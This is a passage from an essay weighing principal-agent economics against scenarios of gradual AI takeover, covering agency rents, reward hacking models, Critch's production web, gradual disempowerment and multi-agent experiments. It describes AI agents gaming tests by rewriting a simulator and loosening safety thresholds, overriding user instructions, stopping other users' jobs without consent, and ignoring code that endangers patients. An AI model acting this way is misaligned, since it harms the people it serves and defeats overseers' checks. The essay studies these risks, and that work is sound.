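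Hanson asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by picking a cleverer adviser, or when all the available advisers become cleverer, and he suspects the opposite. He finds it even less obvious that maximally clever advisers would leave the child as badly off as possible. He concludes that the burden of argument lies with anyone who says AI will be radically different from the agents economists know. Even if it is, he adds, that doesn't justify trying to solve the problem long before anyone knows the details.

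### Where rents come from

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes the main kinds of ignorance that cause agency problems. In hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal can't observe whether the agent is serving them faithfully. In hidden information, or adverse selection, the principal can't fully judge the agent's abilities before hiring. The paper adds that conflicting goals alone don't create an agency problem, because a principal who knew as much as the agent could in theory write a contract that rewarded good service.

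An example shows how hidden action produces a rent. A manager's project succeeds 90 percent of the time if he works hard and 50 percent of the time if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of $8,000. An owner who could watch him would pay $8,000 for hard work and nothing otherwise, but an owner who sees only the result has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so he will work hard only if the bonus is at least $20,000. He then receives $18,000 on average, which gives him a rent of $10,000 above the cost of his effort.

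If success is worth $100,000, the owner should still pay the bonus. If it is worth $40,000, the bonus costs more than the extra effort brings in, so the owner doesn't offer it and the manager doesn't make the effort. That effort would have cost $8,000 and produced $16,000 on average, so the agency failure loses the $8,000 difference.

Wei Dai asked why competing agents wouldn't bid such rents away. They would in this example if each could pay $10,000 up front for the job. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the general version, in which the principal in effect sells the project to the agent. This arrangement works only if the agent has enough money and doesn't mind the risk.

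The owner here never ends up worse off than without a manager, because they understand the project and can always decline to hire one. Rohin Shah raised this point against Hanson. A rational principal delegates only when doing so leaves them at least as well off as keeping control, so standard models can't represent an AI system that leaves people worse off. The small losses that impressed Hanson therefore result partly from what economists assume about the principal.

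### A job with two tasks

The manager has only one task, but the branch of the theory closest to the measured-goals scenario deals with jobs that have several tasks, some of which nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) introduces the subject with the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of whatever is on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to improve her rating.

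In the model, the agent divides effort between a measured task, *t*₁, and an unmeasured one, *t*₂. The effort costs the agent *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the principal, who sees only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*². The wage is *αx* + *β*, so *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the strength of the incentive. The agent chooses the efforts that maximize *αt*₁ − *C*. Knowing this, the principal chooses *α* to maximize

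*B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*²,

where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and the last term is the cost of making pay depend on luck. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best incentive is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises, and *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. When the tasks compete for the agent's time, *C*₁₂ is positive. The principal should then weaken the incentive, and by more when the unmeasured task is more valuable.

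Without a bonus, a hypothetical teacher would spend 10 hours a week on tested skills and 10 on untested ones. Each hour is worth 3 to the school. Changing her hours on tested skills by *u* and on untested skills by *v* has a cost to her of ½*u*² + ½*v*² + ½*uv*. If the test measures her effort perfectly, the formula gives a bonus of 3 − 3 × ½ = 1.5 per tested hour.

| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to the school | Cost to the teacher | Net value |
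|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 63 | 1.5 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 66 | 6 | 60 |
| 4.5 | 16 | 7 | 69 | 13.5 | 55.5 |

A bonus of 3 equals the value of a tested hour, and would be right if testing covered the whole job. Because testing covers only part of it, that bonus does no better than none. If an untested hour were worth 6, the best bonus would be zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If the school could measure both tasks and paid 3 for each, the net value would be 66. Being unable to measure one task therefore lowers the net value by 4.5, even when the school sets the best bonus it can.

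Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many employees get a fixed salary. They also prove that a homeowner should pay a builder a flat fee if the job is worthless without care, nobody can measure that care, and any bonus for speed would draw attention away from it. Principals can also restrict what else the agent does on the job, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

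All this supports Hanson, since it describes a sensible way to deal with incomplete measures. But the teacher spends ten hours on untested skills because she is motivated to do so herself. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that such effort matters a great deal in these models, because a fixed salary works only if the agent will do something useful without a bonus.

### Whether anyone can weaken an AI system's incentives

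*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay "has no purchase" on it. The agent's decisions still diverge from what the principal would choose, because nobody can specify the objective completely and the agent acts on information the principal never sees. But how hard a developer's training pushes the system toward a high score is similar to the school's bonus.

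A language model has already learned a great deal from human writing before developers start training it for reward. They can penalize it for moving too far from that starting point, or stop the training early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, represent this as choosing behavior *P* to maximize

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − *D*(*P*‖*P*₀),

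where *D* measures how far *P* has moved from the starting behavior *P*₀. The number *λ* does the same job as the teacher's bonus. They prove, under a mild condition, that however little information designers can supply about what they want, some proxy and some positive *λ* give a better result than the starting behavior. They don't show how to find either one. The school could calculate its bonus because it knew what an untested hour was worth, and a developer often lacks exactly that information.

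Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. If people give a quality the weight *w*, the system gives it (1 − *λ*)*w* when nobody evaluates it and *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* when somebody does, where *r* is the reward attached to it. *λ* measures how far the evaluation drives the system, as opposed to goals it has absorbed from its designers. Whenever *λ* is above zero, the system puts too little effort, or at best the right amount, into the unevaluated qualities. Wang and Huang therefore call reward hacking a structural inevitability.

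The size of the loss depends on *λ*. If two qualities are equally important, one of them is evaluated with *r* = *w*, and results rise with the square root of effort, a *λ* of 0.2 moves the split of effort from 50:50 to about 61:39 and loses 0.6 percent of the achievable value. A *λ* of 0.9 moves it to 99:1 and loses 23 percent. Wang and Huang compare the system with a perfect one, so even the larger loss doesn't mean people would be better off without the system.

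Wang and Huang also prove that as an agent gets more tools, evaluation covers a shrinking fraction of the qualities that matter, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred tools in 4,950. But this fraction is a count of qualities and doesn't reflect how important the uncovered ones are. Wang and Huang also dismiss using one overall score because a single number covers only one dimension. This seems wrong, since a score that gave every quality its proper weight would cause no distortion.

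Someone who buys a finished system can't change how hard its developer trained it. The buyer can still use the restrictions that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend as a substitute for incentives, such as limiting the agent's access or having a person approve its decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the drawback of loosening them: a principal who lets an agent do more has less to review, but more can go wrong. Buyers can also give instructions. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that language models respond to contracts and to what others can observe. But instructions may not be enough. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) is about personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to users they infer to be wealthy, even when the user has told them not to.

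So this option is mostly open to developers. Whether they use it depends partly on whether a company that trains its models less hard for measurable results can keep its customers.

### Modest rents and a shrinking share

In comments for the review *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020), Christiano denied that his scenario needs very high agency rents. He said AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, much as a rising China makes Americans better off as long as there is no conflict. The problem, he said, was that people also care about their share of influence over the future. Rents would enrich AI systems as a group, and humanity would then face a competitor for the first time.

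Ordinary rents could have this effect if they accumulated. Suppose the world's wealth grows by 20 percent a year, and each year 5 percent of what people own passes to AI systems that keep it. No single year looks like a disaster, but after 14 years people own slightly less than half of everything, even though they are more than six times as rich as when they started.

Carlier and Davidson point out that agency theory can help estimate the size of the rents but doesn't cover what agents do with them. If an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, economists would not count the death as an agency rent. On this reading, Hanson's evidence about modest losses is compatible with the scenario.

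However, the 2019 essay describes companies that profit from extortion and theft and says that people get richer "for a while", which sounds like an absolute loss. Carlier and Davidson concede that, without further clarification, Hanson's interpretation was reasonable. Christiano's answer also places most of the harm in a later conflict over power or resources, which needs a separate argument.

Losses might also stop growing in proportion to activity. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns it a proxy score. The agent's objective includes both the score and the firm's profit. When agents divert more capacity, human wages fall and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws capacity back. But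 diversion also raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. This loss would reduce profits but not proxy scores, so a higher chance of it makes useful work less attractive to the agents.

The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion, so a gradual change could end in a jump. For now, Pinter's central estimates favor Hanson because they imply only one possible outcome, with relatively little diversion. He got those estimates by asking frontier AI models for plausible values, so they are informed guesses rather than measurements.

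### Whether smarter agents do more harm

In the comments under Hanson's post, Christiano objected that the standard models assume the principal is infinitely clever too. He thought most economists would treat a gap in intelligence like a gap in information, since a conclusion that only the agent can work out is in effect hidden from the principal. Hanson replied that only certain information causes trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter people don't seem to make worse agents. He said that some models combined a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent and still showed no huge extra rents, and that anyone who disagreed should produce a concrete model.

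Carlier and Davidson looked for papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's and found only two. Takuro Yamashita, an economist they consulted, explained that the questions economists usually ask call for a limited agent. A LessWrong reader who praised the review pointed out that it doesn't describe the search, which matters because the argument relies heavily on papers not existing. Still, if the search was even roughly complete, the main reason economists haven't found that smarter agents do more harm is that they have rarely studied the question.

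The principal in most models also knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, another economist, gave Carlier and Davidson the example of someone who rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide, unaware that a chemical reaction could cut it but would indirectly kill everyone. The reward then encourages the agent to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption, and he warned against concluding from the literature that they can't happen. Carlier and Davidson had in mind the older fear of a single AI system that suddenly becomes far more capable, but the people in the sensor story also fail to foresee what their systems will do.

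Hanson answered in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's review. He wrote that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have every reason to add unawareness to their models if leaving it out missed much of what happens. He argued that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. He was unimpressed by the complaint that results in agency theory depend heavily on the details of each model, because critics can say that about any theory. He also said he had never claimed that the literature was strong evidence against high rents, only that it put the burden of argument on the other side.

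He is right that a theory can be sensitive to its assumptions and still be useful. But that sensitivity makes it risky to apply results about human managers to AI systems, whether those results are reassuring or alarming.

Since then, researchers have supplied models of the kind he asked for. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts at random. In their example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for preventing power outages and passing simulated safety tests. A clumsy agent would achieve little, but a very capable one loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, and exposes the grid to a catastrophic blackout. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that there is a "capability trap", a range in which a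 more capable agent leaves the principal worse off because it starts working to undermine its own evaluation.

These models show that greater intelligence can make an agency problem worse. But Marklund and colleagues assume that nobody revises the proxy and, in their main theorem, that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Wang and Huang assume that evaluation never improves as the agent becomes more capable. How far the results apply to real AI systems therefore depends on whether people can keep correcting their measures, which Ngo and Christiano were already debating.

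### Rulers and their advisers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch with three historical cases. Richard III deposed the boy king Edward V of England, whose protector he was, and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts and other institutions will punish for serious abuses. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI systems in the same way.

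Hanson replied that there have been many agency failures, including some with smart agents, but that a few examples hardly show that the problem is larger on average when agents are smarter. A LessWrong commenter made the objection more precise, saying that the relevant comparison is between how often advisers depose child rulers and how often they depose adult rulers, who are closer to them in ability. Armstrong had no such figures, and his remark that many adult emperors and tsars had also been deposed does not show that the gap in ability matters.

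Another commenter objected to focusing on the average, because a single powerful system that turned on its principal might be enough to cause a catastrophe. More capable agents could bring greater successes but also rarer and much worse failures. This concern is reasonable for Part II of the 2019 essay, where one failure can set off others.

Some political theory does link ability to danger. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* presents a formal model in which less competent subordinates are more loyal, and dictators who care about economic performance hire competent ones and lose power sooner. This undermines the claim that clever agents are no more dangerous than others, at least where no court protects the principal. The dictators may still have chosen well, since they got better economic results in return for a shorter reign.

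Carlier and Davidson gave enforcement less weight than Armstrong did. They argued that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. A commenter doubted this, since people might accept small losses from a very useful system and discover too late that a rare failure could be enormous. In the measured-goals scenario, most people are getting richer and have little reason to stop using AI systems.

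### What survives

Carlier and Davidson concluded that economists' results don't transfer easily to AI risk, but that new agency models could still be valuable. Garfinkel, who had recommended Hanson's critique as worth exploring, later said their conclusion had largely persuaded him, though he thought there was more work to do.

Anyone who predicts that badly measured goals will make people poorer in absolute terms still has to supply the argument Hanson asked for. Carlier and Davidson report a historical reason for this from Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder, and life has kept improving.

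The version about a shrinking share of influence avoids that argument but requires AI systems to keep some of what they gain. Hanson compares them to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence, and Christiano agrees that AI systems would become rich only through agency rents. An AI system might hold its gains as money, computing power or influence over people, but a system that its owner switches off after every task may be unable to hold anything. Developers can also copy AI systems cheaply, which makes each one easy to replace and should lower rents. But copies of the same model may coordinate easily, which Hanson lists among the conditions that make agents harder to manage.

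His argument about timing is weaker now than it was in 2019, when he compared work on the problem to worrying about cars in the year 1000. Companies now use AI agents every day, and researchers can measure what those agents do. The programming tests by Zhao and colleagues bear on two of his premises. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, as he would expect. But the worst gaps widened as programs got longer, and they would have stayed the same if losses had only grown in proportion to the work.

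## Whether competition and regulation would stop the drift

In the gradual-failure stories, people hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise lose to rivals who do, and governments fail to stop them. Richard Ngo thought this pressure would be weak. In 2021 he asked what would make a police department give an AI system enough power to deceive and coerce the public against the department's wishes. Voters would have to watch results so closely that politicians had no choice, and Ngo said he would be happy if voters started scrutinizing laws at all. Politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP, although few goals are easier to measure. He thought most key institutions were almost invulnerable to over-optimization.

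### How strong the pressure is

Companies face more competition than police departments, but Ngo pointed out that the biggest technology firms have a lot of slack, often as huge cash reserves. Governments can fairly easily punish even the largest companies, and they already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms than the ones Christiano describes. Ngo also expected AI to make society rich enough to tolerate a great deal of inefficiency. He allowed for races to the bottom in a few areas, such as addictive news feeds, but he thought most firms compete through innovation, which is hard to measure. A stagnant economy might force them to be as efficient as possible, but an AI boom would bring growth instead.

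Competition might even discourage firms from relying on crude measures, since Ngo thought that those that do tend to lose to more farsighted rivals. He made an exception for organizations whose success depends on pleasing politicians who look only at simple metrics.

Markets punish failures that customers can see. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a fictional scenario, Holden Karnofsky describes customer-service systems that give false information and say offensive things until their developers train this out of them. Some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, because nobody can sell an unsafe product. Later in the story, more capable systems learn to avoid getting caught. When one developer warns of a disaster, a colleague answers that the disaster he is trying to prevent is a competitor getting to market first. OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot, which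 fits the first half of this story, but it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which counts against the second half.

Christiano replied to Ngo that he wasn't predicting fiercer competition. He claimed that AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, so organizations with measurable goals would do better even if competition stayed the same, and would control a growing share of resources. He attributed their advantage mainly to internal coherence and stability. A charity that wants to attract donors can judge each campaign by the number who sign up, while one that wants to make people wiser may argue for years about whether it has succeeded.

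This answer holds even if organizations have slack, because an organization can lose influence without going bankrupt. Suppose organizations with measurable goals grow by 6 percent a year and all others by 5 percent. No organization fails, but the first group doubles in size relative to the second in about 73 years. If AI raised the first group's growth to 20 percent, the doubling would take about five years. The argument therefore depends on how large an advantage AI gives organizations with measurable goals, and Christiano offered no estimate.

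Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about rivalry between countries. Ngo wrote that the United States didn't seem very concerned about falling behind China, and Christiano replied that this was among the main concerns of American policymakers, especially in defense. Ngo thought that even a new cold war would depend on a few pivotal technologies and would not require countries to remake their whole societies. A government racing for economic growth might also supervise its companies more closely, which would help prevent the harms in the story.

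### A loyal company in the production web

Andrew Critch relied much more heavily on competition. The companies in his production web automate, trade with one another and eventually use up what people need to live. In the comments, Christiano asked why they would do this if their AI systems served the shareholders. He argued that a loyal company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, but would pay the proceeds to its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought that the systems in the story were misaligned with their individual owners in the usual way.

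Critch answered that the harm came from a failure to bargain. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. Because the meetings make the company slower than its rivals, the board tells the system to carry on without meeting, even though the system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach.

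Suppose ten automated cement companies draw water from the same river, and each has its own group of shareholders living nearby. Extra pumping earns a company $10 million and does $30 million of damage, which falls equally on the ten groups. The table shows the result for one company's shareholders.

| | The other nine hold back | The other nine pump |
|---|---|---|
| This company holds back | $0 | −$27 million |
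| This company pumps | +$7 million | −$20 million |

Pumping leaves this company's shareholders $7 million better off whatever the other companies do, so a system perfectly loyal to them pumps. When all ten companies pump, each group of shareholders loses $20 million. Critch had in mind this kind of harm, which happens without any system disobeying or deceiving anyone.

On Christiano's account, a loyal system would also tell its board that all ten companies were heading for a loss and that a limit on pumping would prevent it. The other nine boards would hear the same from their own systems, and the shareholders could ask the government to impose the limit. Christiano called a system that kept the directors content while the river dried up "a paradigm example of being misaligned". The shareholders would also still own the company's earnings and could spend them on another water supply.

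Competition can explain why loyal companies damage something they share, but not why Critch's companies stop benefiting their owners or why nobody can switch them off. Christiano is right that those outcomes require misaligned machines. Rohin Shah, summarizing both 2021 stories, thought that poor coordination and poor alignment each made the stories much more plausible, and that neither story would be very plausible if people largely fixed either problem.

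Some of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned that tiny imperfections compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. By the same arithmetic, a system that kept 99.99 percent of the board's intentions at each decision would keep only 37 percent after 10,000 decisions. But errors compound this way only if nothing corrects them, and a system trying to serve the board would presumably look for its own mistakes.

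One commenter suggested that the main question was how hard the board's checks would be. If a small team could do a check in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and easing the competition might be enough to keep it under control. If each check took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, alignment would be the main problem.

Christiano also thought that companies which cared about people would lose very little by it. He estimated that if he saved 95 percent while the average savings rate was 99 percent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, his share would fall by only about a third. Taxes usually move more than that from high savers to low savers. This argument is a good reply to the idea that machines which reinvest everything must soon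 own everything. It also makes his answer to Ngo harder to defend, because small advantages would be just as slow to concentrate resources in organizations with measurable goals.

Critch expected the advantage to come from cooperation. In his example, two countries both want to preserve human values, but one develops a business culture focused only on efficiency. This culture grows too gradually to alarm the country's leaders, and the other country copies it to keep up. The two business cultures then cooperate with each other better than the two governments do, because they share a simple goal. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values may outcompete divided ones.

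Christiano asked for a concrete case. He couldn't see why competition would favor American manufacturers who freely shared their methods with Chinese ones, since they would lose money. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both gained from it. But loyal companies could make the same deal, so the example doesn't show why disloyal ones would win. Another reader doubted that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object.

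Carl Shulman argued that governments would intervene. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world total of over $130 trillion, China produced more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought that if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, they could reach an agreement because there were so few of them, and they would have the power to enforce it.

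A commenter replied with a scenario in which war begins even though every AI system is well-intentioned. Military AI systems persuade their leaders to accept automatic threats of retaliation, and the fighting then moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that were so bad at predicting the result. The commenter thought leaders might do so if the systems had performed well at everything else.

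### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have much more time than the scenarios allow. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They argue that inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products happen at different speeds. In their view, where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations have to change how they work and regulators hold them back. They also consider benchmark scores a poor guide to economic effects, because the scores measure progress in methods.

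They also dispute the second step of the argument, in which people hand over control to AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will stay mainly with people and organizations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. On this view, a bank could use software that picks loans better than any employee and still not let it lend money without approval.

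If they are right about the pace, Ngo's academic disciplines would have decades to study AI systems before society depended on them. Their evidence is strongest for fields such as medicine, where regulators already decide what people may use. Software has moved much faster. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that by the end of 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, would write more than 20 percent of the changes that programmers publish on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Most of the companies in the production web would be in construction, materials and manufacturing, which probably fall between medicine and software.

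Slow adoption doesn't rule out a gradual failure, however, because a handover that takes decades could still end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, because they reject a very rapid takeoff, they see no need to picture the world beyond the period they describe. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan's comments to mean that over the next few decades AI could gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. If that is what he expects, his forecast covers the years when the drift would begin but ends before it would become serious.

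It is also hard to say what would prove either side wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay states a worldview rather than defending a single proposition. In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. The two sides make opposite predictions about what share of important decisions organizations will let AI systems make without approval, so that share would be a better test than the speed of adoption.

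### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if AI improves only incrementally and no system ever seeks power. They think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people's labor and thinking. They add that this need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

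They illustrate this with the American economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. People can buy a cup of coffee because others worked to produce it and because they earned the money by working themselves. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer give people influence over what the economy produces. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to represent its citizens.

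They list four pressures toward replacing people:

- Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that don't.
- A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, but it takes years to train a person.
- Human workers come with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and AI systems have few equivalents.
- Once people expect a job to disappear, they and their employers stop investing in the skills it needs.

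The third pressure partly reverses Ngo's point about regulation, because rules that protect workers also make it cheaper to replace them. Rules about products are different, because a regulator can require proof that a medical treatment is safe whether a person or a machine designed it.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not make up for another's failure. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. This is a better reason to doubt that politics would correct the drift than the 2019 essay gives, since it holds even if everyone understands what is happening.

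They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Christiano's question to Critch applies here too, but they have a better answer, because many people may own few or no shares in the companies. If the cement companies' shareholders all lived in another country, loyal systems would pump the river dry and no board would ask for a limit. That would be a disaster for the people living near the river, but the shareholders would still be in control.

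For humanity as a whole to lose control, AI systems must also escape their owners' control. Kulveit and colleagues say that people may be unable to oversee AI labor because it will be too fast, large and complex. They cite Christiano's 2019 essay for this, so their argument is not independent evidence for that part of the stories.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It notes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a real gap, because AI companies need chip factories, power stations and investors, and most of these depend on customers who earn wages. If wages collapsed, investment in AI might collapse too, which would slow the process. AI-run firms could avoid this by buying from one another, as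 they do in the production web, but they would have to build that trade before human demand fell.

Ngo had already offered historical evidence against the idea that institutions look after only the people they need. Over the past few centuries, the treatment of slaves, women, non-Europeans and animals improved, although all of them started with little power. He mostly credited the moral concerns of elites, backed by public opinion in wealthy countries, and noted that Britain ended its slave trade at great expense. Slavery also shows that people can be treated appallingly even when an economy depends on their labor. Ngo thought that even if automation made most human skills worthless, as engines did to horses' skills, people who still had political power could use it to demand a share of the wealth.

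Kulveit and colleagues reply to the historical record in general terms. They write that even the worst past regimes depended on people, and that this dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Ngo's examples also involve human elites with human consciences. They are reassuring about a world where a small group of people owns the machines, but much less so about one where the machines make the decisions.

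### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can now test on a small scale whether AI agents that each serve their own user faithfully do badly as a group. Paliskara and colleagues gave several users an agent each, had all the agents draw on one shared resource, and compared the result with that of a single agent serving everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their code merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

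The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested. The first two rows show the percentage of the best achievable value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient who had given up the slot.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the most effective remedy |
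|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than one agent for everyone, in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Code deadline | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 95 |

Paliskara and colleagues used simple remedies. In the first setting, they added a team lead that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's jobs by value. In the second, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority worked about as well as adding a lead. In the clinic, they told every agent to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments.

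Most of the failures looked more like poor teamwork than ruthless competition. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had usually been sent the relevant request but often hadn't read it yet. When the software blocked purchases until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 percent of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when they tried again without this block.

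One result resembles Critch's concern. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that chose agents only by the group's output might therefore select ones that override other people's wishes.

Another experiment bears on the claim that similar systems will cooperate especially well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and had eight jobs to complete. The GPT-5.6 Sol groups completed an average of 6 jobs, compared with 5.1 when every agent in a group also received the same number and 7.25 when each received a different number. Identical agents tended to make identical choices and get in each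 other's way. Sharing a goal, as in Wei Dai's suggestion, may still help once agents have a way to divide the work.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for the same organization. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

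With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

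Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it endangered patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or passed it on. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same behavior explained much less on the news task.

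Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and to make one programmer safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code. This brought sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. It worked nearly as well on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

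Critch and Christiano could each cite this result in support of their views. The models behaved better alone than in teams, so making each one safe by itself was not enough, as Critch would expect. But Christiano could call an agent misaligned if it finds a program endangering patients and says nothing, since that is hardly what its operators want. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm.

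None of these experiments reproduces a market. The runs ended when the task did, so successful agents didn't gain resources and unsuccessful ones didn't go out of business. The experiments can't test whether competition favors measurable goals, or whether Critch's efficient business culture would spread. They also left out the regulators, courts and angry customers that Ngo relies on. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and deliberately set conflicting goals, so some teams may simply have given more weight to cost.

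The experiments are more informative about what happens inside an organization that replaces its staff with AI agents. Human organizations have the same problem with responsibility, and many appoint a safety officer to deal with it, which is almost exactly what worked in the experiments. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary institutional safeguards. But these remedies came from someone outside the group who knew what a good result was and could impose rules. A company's board can do that for its own agents, and a government can do it for the companies in its territory. Nobody has that authority over rival countries, which would have to reach the kind of bargain Shulman expects.

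## Whether the loss of control would be permanent

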